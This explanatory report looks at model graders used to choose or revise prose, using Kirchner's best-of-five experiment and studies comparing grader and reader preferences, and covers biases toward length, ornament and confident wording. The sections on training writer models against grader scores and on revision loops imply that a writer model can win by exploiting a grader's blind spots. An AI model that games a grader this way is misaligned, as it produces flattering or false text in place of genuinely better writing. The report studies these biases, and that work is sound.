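# Using a model grader to improve prose: why graders can prefer worse text than the original

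## What is a model grader, and how did one come to choose the worse paragraph?

A model grader is a large language model (LLM) used to judge a piece of text. It reads the text along with a set of instructions and returns a number, a choice between two versions, or a written criticism. Researchers mostly call it an "LLM judge", after "LLM-as-a-judge", the name Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used for the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Software engineers use "grader" more loosely. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word for any means of scoring a system's output, including ordinary code and human reviewers. Below, "grader" always means a language model.

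Much of the early work on graders aimed at comparing chatbots, but many people now use them to improve writing. A writer model produces or rewrites a text, the grader ranks the results, and the person keeps the highest-ranked one. One model can play both roles. This works only if readers would also prefer the text that the grader ranks higher. Sometimes they wouldn't, and the chosen text is worse than the original, the text before the writer model changed it.

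### What a grader returns

The simplest method is to ask the grader for a single score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, tells the model it is an expert evaluator and asks it to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the number. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two texts and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues also let it declare a tie.

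The number of comparisons grows quickly if every draft is compared with every other, since ten drafts make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Scoring each draft separately scales easily, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences between two texts and can change with a different grader. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), human raters also often agree with one another more when they choose between two responses than when they score them, because choosing is easier. In pairwise grading, the order of the texts can change the verdict. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only when the same text wins both times.

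Either format can include a rubric, a written list of criteria for the grader to apply. The sample prompt above has a basic one, "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". The graders in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) followed stricter rubrics, awarding points to exam answers against defined criteria and levels.

A grader can also write a critique, listing faults and sometimes suggesting fixes. A writer can't tell from a score of 6 alone what to change, so critiques are most useful when someone plans to revise the text.

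### From a verdict to a different text

The most direct way to use a grader is best-of-N selection, which means producing N drafts and keeping the one the grader ranks highest. In *StoryAlign* (2026), researchers had one model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Several reward models then each picked the top-scoring story from every set. A reward model is similar to a prompted grader, but developers train it on examples of people's preferences to give any text a numerical score. Human annotators ranked the same stories, so the researchers could compare each pick with what people liked.

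In a revision loop, a grader scores or criticises a draft, a writer model rewrites it in response, and the new version goes back to the grader. *R2-Write* (2026) used such a loop to produce training examples for a writing model. The grader scored each draft against a rubric and gave detailed feedback. The writer model restated that feedback as its own reasoning, naming each problem and a fix, and then rewrote the draft. The loop stopped when the score reached a set threshold or after three rounds. The researchers capped the rounds partly to save computation and partly to prevent "over-refinement".

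Scores in such loops tend to go up. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) paired a Writer model with an Editor model. The average score rose after each loop with all five Editor models tested, though the gains later became much smaller. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Editor was scoring text that the Writer had revised to suit it. They don't show whether a reader would have noticed any improvement.

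The grader's score can also train the writer model. The model writes many texts, the grader scores them, and a training procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of text become more likely. Developers do this for fiction because they have few other ways to score it. As *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) points out, a program can check an answer in mathematics or run a piece of code, but a short story has no correct answer to check against. Experts could judge the stories, but that is expensive. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which aimed to train a model on stories of about 1,000 words, used a language model to condense an expert evaluator's critiques and scores into a rubric. A weaker and cheaper grader then applied the rubric during training. A bad verdict spoils only one text when the grader is used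 for selection, but in training it can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

### Why people trust graders with the job

People use model graders largely because they are cheaper than human ones. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough figures from earlier studies: a thousand human judgements cost over $1,000 and take days, while a thousand model judgements cost $10 to $50 and take hours. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that a grader with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. A model can easily choose among five versions of every paragraph, a task for which hardly anyone would hire a panel of readers.

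Graders also agree with people fairly often, at least on chat answers. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on how six models answered 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters in 85% of comparisons, and the voters agreed with each other in 81%. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are included, both figures drop to around 65%.

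GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. Many of the comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant. Comparing five drafts of one paragraph by the same writer model is at the hard end of that range, because the drafts differ only slightly and mostly in style.

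Newer results don't settle the question for prose either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as graders and placed 27 in its top tier for human-like or better agreement, but the models were judging whether answers were accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, reports from earlier work that agreement varies with the task and the expertise of the human raters. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate model graders against human ones.

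### The best of five

In June 2026 Jan Hendrik Kirchner published *On Slop* on his blog, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*. Readers had noticed sloppy, machine-sounding language in some of his recent posts, and he wanted to see whether he could fix it. He took his test paragraph from *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, a May post about Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, then a film star, then a state governor, and also made a fortune in property.

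The paragraph argues that such a person should be too rare to exist. The chance of two independent successes is the product of their separate chances, which is tiny. Talents tend to go together, but that correlation weakens among the most extreme people, so it doesn't raise the odds enough. The original makes this case in about 100 words. It opens by calling the argument "dead simple" and ends with "There are eight billion people. He plausibly shouldn't exist." Kirchner called at least two of its phrases sloppy.

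He reduced the paragraph to four bullet points that kept the claims and dropped the wording. A writer model wrote five separate paragraphs from those bullets, and a grader picked the best one.

The winning paragraph is about 175 words long. It opens with "Here's the puzzle", follows with an aphorism about how "rare things multiply badly", and later says "the product rule is brutal". It calls the fact about correlations "one of the most robust findings in statistics" and ends with "And yet there he is." These phrases add drama and emphasis but no step to the argument. Some of the extra length, though, goes to a concrete example, that the tallest person alive isn't the best basketball player, which some readers would welcome.

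Kirchner judged the winner worse than the paragraph he had started with, and concluded that the grader "appears to reward the sloppier prose". His complaint was about style, but the rewrite also introduced a factual error. The original point was that a correlation measured across the whole population overstates the one among extreme people. In the winner, this became the bolder claim that knowing someone is at the very top on one trait "tells you almost nothing about the other", which sounds better but is false for ordinary bell-curve traits. If two traits have a correlation of 0.5, a person four standard deviations above average on the first will be, on average, two standard deviations above average on the second, ahead of roughly 97% of people. The same person is, however, unlikely to top both lists.

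Still, the best-of-five result alone doesn't show that the grader chose badly. It chose among five rewrites, and the original was not one of them. If all five were worse than the original, even a perfect grader would have returned a worse paragraph. The result could be due entirely to the writer model.

In a follow-up, Kirchner compared human-written text with model-rewritten text without knowing which was which, and had a grader judge them too. He preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the grader preferred it in only 5%. Choosing at random would have matched his preferences far more often. Reversing the grader's ranking would not easily fix this, because the lowest-ranked of several drafts is not simply the opposite of the highest-ranked. He then built a different pipeline from narrower checks and got better results.

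Kirchner didn't say how many pairs the 90% and 5% figures came from. A figure of 5% needs at least about twenty, and even with twenty, a split of eighteen human texts to one is far too wide to put down to luck. The bigger worry is that he was the only rater. In a later blind test of 40 paragraphs, described in the same post, he admitted that he knew some of the human originals, though he also got some of those wrong. A writer who recognises his own paragraph is no longer judging it blind, and he may be fond of it.

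The "human-written" Schwarzenegger paragraph probably wasn't written entirely by a human, because Kirchner drafts his posts section by section with Claude. In a comment under the forum username Jan, he said that he works out the claims and their order, asks Claude for a first paragraph, edits or rewrites it, and moves on to the next. He then makes several editing passes over the whole post. Some of the texts in the follow-up may also be partly machine-written. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since mixing machine prose into the human side should make the two sides harder to tell apart. But it means the comparison was between edited text and unedited model text, which is slightly different from comparing human and machine writing.

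So the case is a clear example of the failure, and thin evidence about how often it happens.

### What counts as slop, and what counts as worse

"Slop" has several meanings. The programmer Simon Willison uses it for AI-generated content that is unrequested and unreviewed. This describes how the text reached its readers but not what is wrong with it. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) treats slop as something a reader can recognise on the page. It separates this from detecting AI authorship, since people can write slop too and models don't always write it.

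Kirchner argues that the word "slop" conflates two problems. The first is bad thinking, which makes writing superficial, contradictory or incoherent. It is much older than language models, but they have made it faster to turn a half-formed idea into a clean, confident page. The second is the recognisable style of chat models, marked at first by recurring words and more recently by recurring rhythms. The two often appear together, and readers who have learned to associate them may stop reading when they notice the style. But either can occur without the other. They also need different repairs, since removing stock phrases doesn't correct a false claim. In what follows, slop means text that readers would recognise as careless machine output, whether because of empty content, a formulaic style or both.

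In this report, a paragraph is worse than another if readers who don't know where either came from like it less. They must not know because someone who knows that a machine wrote a paragraph may mark it down for that reason alone, and an author may mark up a paragraph he remembers writing. This definition also separates how good a paragraph is from whether readers can tell that a machine wrote it. A paragraph with every habit of a chat model counts as worse only if those readers like it less.

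## How common is the preference for machine prose, and do readers share it?

Kirchner's test had a single rater, who had also written some of the texts. Several research groups have run larger tests in which model graders and people judged the same texts. The graders usually rated machine prose higher than people did, but people disagreed with each other, and in some of the tests ordinary readers preferred the machine text too.

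### A grader that gave full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 200 short stories. Half came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from premises that others post. For the other half, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other premises on the same forum.

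A group of 115 people read the stories one at a time and rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The grader, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, used the same scale and definitions. It scored each quality in a separate prompt so that a high mark for fluency could not raise the mark for originality. Neither the people nor the grader was told who had written each story. The table gives average scores for seven of the qualities.

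| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Grader, human stories | Grader, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
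| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers rated the two sets nearly equally. They gave the machine stories slightly higher averages on 10 of the 11 qualities, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The grader scored the machine stories significantly higher on all 11. On six qualities, including overall creativity, it gave every one of the 100 machine stories 5 out of 5.

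A grader that gives every machine story a perfect score for creativity is no use for best-of-N selection, because it would rate five machine drafts as equally creative. The perfect scores also hide how strong its preference is. On overall creativity, the grader's gap between human and machine stories was 0.10 points, about the same as the readers' gap of 0.11, but the grader had already given the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5. On novelty, where there was more room for a gap, the grader's was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15.

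Still, this grader did not choose text that readers clearly thought worse. Readers gave the machine stories a small lead over the human ones, which were amateur work, and the grader exaggerated that lead. Readers put the human stories ahead only on surprise, and that difference could easily be chance.

The readers' verdict of "nearly equal" is also less reliable than it looks. Each story received only about two ratings. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian was comparing machine prose with a machine translation of human prose. This probably made the two sets seem more alike.

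Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the grader ranked the human stories as readers did, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. With only two ratings per story, the readers' averages are noisy, which would lower the correlation for any grader. But the noise should be similar for every quality, so it doesn't explain why the grader did so much worse on surprise than on elaboration. The grader's creativity scores correlated mainly with its elaboration scores, whereas the readers' creativity scores correlated with their scores for novelty, originality and surprise.

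### A clear reversal

*LitReview Arena* (2026) describes a case where a grader favoured the text that people liked less. Experts and a grader, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, judged literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the grader's verdicts on overall usefulness gave the human writers an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point gap means that the stronger side wins about ten times out of eleven, so a gap of 2,180 points implies that the grader almost never preferred a human review to one by GPT-5.2.

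The same grader did reasonably well on coverage (whether a review included the papers it should), where its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'. It did worse at judging a review's structure and whether the evidence supported the claims. The researchers suspect that it scored the fluency typical of models as if it were quality. They had not calibrated it against human ratings, but few people who ask a model to pick the best draft do that either. A literature review is also closer than a short story to the kind of explanatory paragraph Kirchner was trying to improve.

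### Experts and other readers disagree

Other readers may not share the experts' view of machine prose. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected ratings from experts, members of the public and graders. They asked 60 people and 60 models to write a creative story of at most five sentences for each of four sets of three cue words, using all three words in the set, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". They then removed stories that were much too short or too long, which left 431.

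The "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. They and three model graders (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all the stories, and 96 members of the public rated 273 of them. On creativity, the experts gave the human stories an average of 3.58 out of 5 and the machine stories 2.33. The public rated the machine stories higher, at 3.65 compared with 2.45 for the human ones. The graders did too, by a wider margin, at 4.26 compared with 2.41.

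The researchers then tested which measurable features predicted each group's ratings. The experts favoured stories that differed in content from the others written for the same cue words. The public and the graders rated such stories lower and rated stories with larger vocabularies higher. The machine stories were longer and had larger vocabularies, but were repetitive as a group. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice.

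This may have more to do with how much each person read than with expertise. The two experts read all 431 stories, roughly half of them by machines, and would have seen the same themes and phrases repeatedly. Members of the public read about 14 stories each on average, so they had much less chance to notice the repetition. If so, regular readers of a blog are more like the experts, because they see the same stock phrases over many posts and grow tired of ones that seem fine in a single paragraph.

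When asked whether a person or a machine had written each story, the experts were right 94% of the time, so a dislike of machine writing could have affected their scores. But the public guessed right 81% of the time and still rated the machine stories higher. When they explained how they had told the stories apart, though, they described the machine ones as wordy and convoluted, with "lots of pointless adjectives", and the human ones as easier to follow and more enjoyable, so people can apparently rate a story as creative without liking it much.

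In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) asked readers directly about enjoyment. They took ten winning stories, each about 500 words long, from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a short premise, then wrote a new story from the premise without seeing the original, much as Kirchner's writer model had worked from bullet points. The 101 readers, who didn't know where the stories came from, made 505 comparisons and found the machine version more enjoyable in 67% of them. Because the human stories were competition winners, amateurish writing doesn't easily explain the result.

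Klinge and colleagues argue that models produce kitsch, work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal, with familiar emotions in a polished, conventional form. Whether their readers agreed depended on how they defined the word. The machine story was named as kitschier in 85% of votes from readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content, but in only 32% from those who defined it as bad art. The definition made little difference to which story people enjoyed. Some readers seem to have enjoyed the kitsch itself. Those who defined it as writing that is instantly easy to take in enjoyed the machine story 80% of the time when they judged it kitschier, and 52% of the time when they didn't.

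The 67% is a rough figure because the study used only ten pairs and one 2024 model. No model grader judged the stories, so the study is evidence only about readers. It weakens the assumption that people dislike a formula once they recognise it.

In a larger study that received wide press coverage in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 people to rate short stories for quality and engagement. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reported that people liked the AI stories more, particularly when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the study appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making*, and each participant read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT. With only three stories on each side, one very good or very dull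 story could account for much of the difference, however many people took part. The researchers also told participants who had supposedly written the story, sometimes falsely, so the test wasn't blind.

Other readers have preferred the human version. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), participants read human and machine translations of books and marked wording they thought poor. They marked at least a tenth of the words in 41.7% of the machine-translated passages, against 11.9% of the human ones. Most were pleasantly surprised by the quality of the machine translations, and several said that these lacked the usual signs of AI writing, but in general they still preferred the human ones. In the story studies, a reader might prefer the machine's plot, but two translations of the same book share a plot and differ mainly in their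 prose. This makes them a useful comparison for a model's rewrite of a paragraph, which should keep the original argument.

### What happens when the grader sees a label

One prominent result seems to contradict these findings. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found that graders strongly favour human writing, and do so more than people. The human texts came from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions for 30 of those styles. Then 556 people and 13 models picked the version that better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

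| Labels | People | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

When the labels were swapped, people chose the machine version 13.7 percentage points more often, and graders chose it 34.3 points more often. The texts were the same, so the change came from the labels. For the Cockney version, graders chose GPT-4's text in 9 of 39 trials with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped ones. The graders' stated reasons changed too. One model praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling for its commitment to the accent when the text was labeled as hers, and another called the same text "caricatured" when it was labeled as AI-written.

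Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got a similar effect, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. People respond to labels similarly. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments on this with 27,491 participants.

These findings don't contradict each other, because a grader can favour the style of machine prose and still mark down text labelled as machine-written. Tutone and colleagues' grader was given no labels, and it favoured machine-written stories. A person choosing between drafts normally gives the grader no labels either, so only the preference for machine style matters.

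The figure for unlabelled texts is harder to reconcile with the other studies. The 13 graders chose the machine text 49.4% of the time, which shows no preference for it. This may be because Haverals and Martin asked which text fitted a style better, not which was better written. A request for Cockney, a sonnet or a text without the letter "e" also pushes a model well away from a chatbot's usual register. Queneau's book may also have been in some graders' training data. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote versions and judged the versions from all 14. Without labels, they chose the machine text 54.5% of the time, a much weaker preference than in *LitReview Arena*. How much a grader favours machine prose evidently depends on the texts and on the question.

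### Several graders can share one mistake

Using several graders instead of one helps less than one might hope, because graders can agree with one another and still disagree with human experts. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese writing in 12 genres, from fiction to contracts, and compared the scores that five models and human experts gave to individual texts. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.67. The models' scores also correlated with one another, at above 0.5, but two of the models, GLM-4 and GPT-4o, agreed very poorly with the experts. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the experts most closely.

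The same pattern appears in the five-sentence stories, where the three graders agreed with each other more than the people in either group did and were also the furthest from the experts. If graders share the same preferences, their agreement on a draft is closer to one judgment than to three independent ones.

Feng and colleagues' results also help explain why graders can look much better in published tests than when a writer uses them. The researchers had GPT-4o score texts by nine models against a detailed rubric, averaged the scores for each model, and found a correlation of 0.89 with the experts' averages. Averaging over many texts lets errors on individual ones cancel out, so a grader can put models in roughly the right order while misjudging a great many single texts. That is good enough for ranking models, but not for choosing between two versions of a paragraph, where the grader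 has to be right about those two versions.

Most of the graders in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. Tutone and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to test models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.

### Are the experts just unusual?

One can reasonably argue that the graders are right and the experts have a minority taste. Which text is worse depends on readers' blind preferences, and those readers don't have to be experts. The public rated the machine stories as more creative in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, and enjoyed them more in Klinge and colleagues'. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which compared professionally trained writers with models imitating acclaimed authors, also found that lay readers preferred the AI text.

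But the experts in that study were responding to something in the prose, and were not simply prejudiced against machines. They strongly preferred the human writing when the models worked from a prompt alone, but their preference reversed when the researchers fine-tuned the models, training them further on an author's complete works. A reader who rejected machine text on principle, or who could always spot it, would not have switched preference after fine-tuning changed the prose. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers among the experts were shaken to discover that they had preferred the machine text, and some began to argue that the value of writing lies in the process and not in the result.

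Feng and colleagues' experts seemed to prefer human writing even more decisively. Given a human text and three machine versions, they chose the human one as best in 89.5% of 1,302 cases, and the two experts on each case agreed 96.7% of the time. These figures probably overstate the advantage of human writing. The researchers had built most of the writing instructions from the human texts, so those texts fitted the instructions unusually well. A model had already filtered out the weaker human texts. The experts had also checked the instructions against the originals, so they could probably recognise those texts.

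Agreement among experts shows that their taste isn't random, but other readers don't have to share it. Someone who enjoys a sentimental machine-written story more than a competition winner isn't making a mistake, and a grader that predicts this preference is working correctly. A literature review, however, can be wrong. If the smoother version of a review makes unsupported claims, a lay reader's preference for it doesn't make it the better review.

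The graders also showed stronger preferences than readers did. Tutone and colleagues' grader put one set of stories ahead of another on every quality, though readers found the two about equal. In another comparison, the public favoured machine stories by about 1.2 points and the graders favoured them by 1.85. A person who follows such a grader may get more of a style than even the readers who like it would choose.

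How well the grader predicts readers' preferences therefore depends largely on who the readers are. For a short piece of light fiction with a general audience, the grader may well share their preferences. It is a poor guide to what specialists prefer, or people who have read a lot of machine prose and grown tired of it. Kirchner's readers, who had noticed the machine-sounding language in his posts, seem to belong to the second group.

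## Which features of prose raise a grader's score?

Machine prose differs from human prose in many ways, so the comparisons above can't show which differences affect a grader's scores. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, for example, the machine stories were longer than the human ones and had larger vocabularies, and either difference could have raised their scores.

To find out whether length itself raises a grader's score, an experimenter has to make a text longer without adding content, then see whether the verdict changes. Showing that longer texts usually score higher isn't enough, because longer text is sometimes better. For example, a grader that preferred Kirchner's winning paragraph for its concrete example would be correct. Ornament, confidence and formatting have to be tested the same way. In practice, a language model does most of the rewriting, and it rarely changes only one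 feature.

### Length

Graders sometimes rate longer text higher even when the extra words add nothing, a tendency researchers call verbosity bias. Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of it in 2023. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version for 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 preferred it for two. The graders readily called a tie when two answers were identical.

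But a grader that always picked the shorter text would get a perfect score on the repetitive-list test and still be useless. Soumik (2026) tested padding and completeness separately in *Judging the Judges*, using five models from 2024 and 2025.

The padding test used 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded without adding facts (178 words on average). The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer), with 0 meaning no preference. The completeness test paired 25 thorough answers of about 485 words with copies cut to roughly 40% of their length. The longer text is better in these pairs, and the test measures how often the grader picks it.

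| Grader | Preference for the longer text (padding test) | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The right-hand column needs to be read alongside the other one, because a grader that always chose the longer text would get 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the complete answer every time but slightly favored text without padding, so it wasn't simply choosing the longer text. Llama and the two Gemini models favored the longer text in both tests. Llama 3.3 70B, which favored padding most strongly, also gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity in Tutone and colleagues' study.

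These samples are small. Claude's −0.12 means that in 50 verdicts it favoured the shorter text six more times than the longer one. That could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that Claude didn't reward padding than that it penalised it. Some of Gemini's "expansions" were also shorter than the originals. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the text counted as longer was the original rather than the padded version.

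The prompt also mattered. When Soumik told the graders to analyse the answers step by step before choosing, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a rubric and running each comparison in both orders raised the scores to +0.28 and +0.14. People often add such instructions to make a grader more careful, but here they seem to have increased two of the graders' preference for longer answers. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which a padded answer can appear to have, but most of GPT-4o's increase occurred without the rubric.

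Newer models seem to have moved the other way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. They measured how often a grader chose an answer before and after GPT-4-Turbo padded it. One padded answer begins "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book."

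When the padding was added to the better answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that answer 9 percentage points more often than before, while GPT-4o chose it 4 points less often. All five graders from 2026 also chose it less often, despite an instruction not to let length influence their evaluation: GPT-6.1 Sol by 19 points, Claude Haiku 5.5 by 18, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 12, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 11 and Qwen3.8-27B by 10.

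Padding the worse answer made the 2026 graders choose it only 1 to 4 points less often. They had rarely chosen it without padding, so the rate had little room to fall. An experiment that padded only the worse answer would therefore have suggested that padding barely affects these graders.

Lukassen and colleagues count the penalty for padding as a bias because the facts in the answer hadn't changed. But padding makes an explanation harder to follow, and a grader that marks it down for that reason is arguably right. The penalty is also useful to someone choosing between drafts. However, the results come from maths and science, where extra words are easy to recognise as useless. In a story or an essay, a grader might mistake them for rich detail.

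Verbosity bias depends on the grader. It was severe in some 2023 models, varied between models in 2025, and had reversed in the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Advice to distrust any grader because it scores long answers higher now holds for only some models.

### Ornament

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's GPT models could tell literary writing from an imitation of it. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes the experiment. Heilig began with a plain scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He produced increasingly far-fetched variations by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models repeatedly rated each variation out of 10 for literary quality.

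Heilig found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently scored nonsense above plainer text, even with their reasoning features turned on. The most extreme text, which the models rated highly, was close to gibberish: "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower its rating.

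This test doesn't hold the content fixed, because the final version no longer mentions the man, the street or the camera. But since the text has lost content, something about the wording must explain the higher score, not better content. The AFP report gives no scores, so we can't tell how large the preference is or whether it grows steadily or jumps at some point.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, agreed that the effect can disrupt a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different, because he expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. Ismayilzada and colleagues' study gives his objection some support, since members of the public also rated stories with larger vocabularies as more creative. People might also give three flat sentences a low score for literary quality, and might take the nonsense for experimental poetry. AFP reports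 no human ratings of the same texts, so Heilig's result shows that the models give ornate text higher scores, but not that they favour it more than people do.

Ornament doesn't always raise a score. Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites of 150 maths and science answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. One angry version starts "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer had an emotional tone, the 2026 graders chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often than when its tone was neutral. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop. Still, a grader that scores overwrought language highly in a scene can evidently score it poorly in a calculation. The features that raise a score depend on the kind of text and on the criteria in the prompt.

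### Confidence

Academic writers use hedges, such as "may" and "appears to", to express uncertainty, and boosters, such as "clearly", to express confidence. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, tested how graders respond to both. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They told Claude Opus 5 to write a confident and a cautious version of each paper without changing the scientific content. Six graders then reviewed every version on its own and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

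| Grader | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Average score, confident / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

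All six graders scored the confident version higher on average. The differences can decide whether a paper is accepted, even though they look small. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%.

Because the rewrites changed hedges and boosters together, the researchers also edited each separately and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash grade the results. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, significant only for Claude, and adding boosters to the cautious papers didn't reliably help. So these graders penalised hedges more than they rewarded boosters.

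The cautious versions, however, had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals, while the confident versions only went from 1.5 hedges to 0.8. This may be why the cautious papers scored below the originals with all six graders, whereas the confident ones scored significantly above them with only two. Adding an occasional "perhaps" should therefore lower a paper's score less than the table suggests.

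A more basic objection is that a hedge is part of the content. In a sample passage, the original has "while preserving" a paper's research content, and the cautious version has "seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim because someone can try and fail. The cautious versions also scored lower than the confident ones (0.895 against 0.965) on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original. A grader that gives a weaker claim a lower score may be responding to content rather than style. But the evidence behind the paper is the same in both versions, and a reviewer should care more about the evidence than about how boldly the author describes it.

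A grader's preference for confident sentences is risky for anyone improving prose, because those sentences can be false. In Kirchner's winning paragraph, a true statement about correlations had become a bolder, false one. Nobody knows whether the boldness helped the paragraph win, but a grader that gives hedged sentences lower scores is unlikely to have penalized the change.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied vocabulary, which bears on Heilig's result. Claude rewrote each paper once in the richer, more varied English associated with native writers and once in the plainer English associated with non-native writers, keeping both grammatical. None of the six graders showed a significant preference. The researchers then told three of the graders to put substantial weight on linguistic style and presentation, and reran 126 of the papers. GPT-5.5 scored the richer version higher 6.8 times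 as often as the plainer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times. A grader that ignores richer vocabulary when assessing research may therefore reward it when asked to judge the writing, as it would be when used to improve prose.

### Formatting and other surface cues

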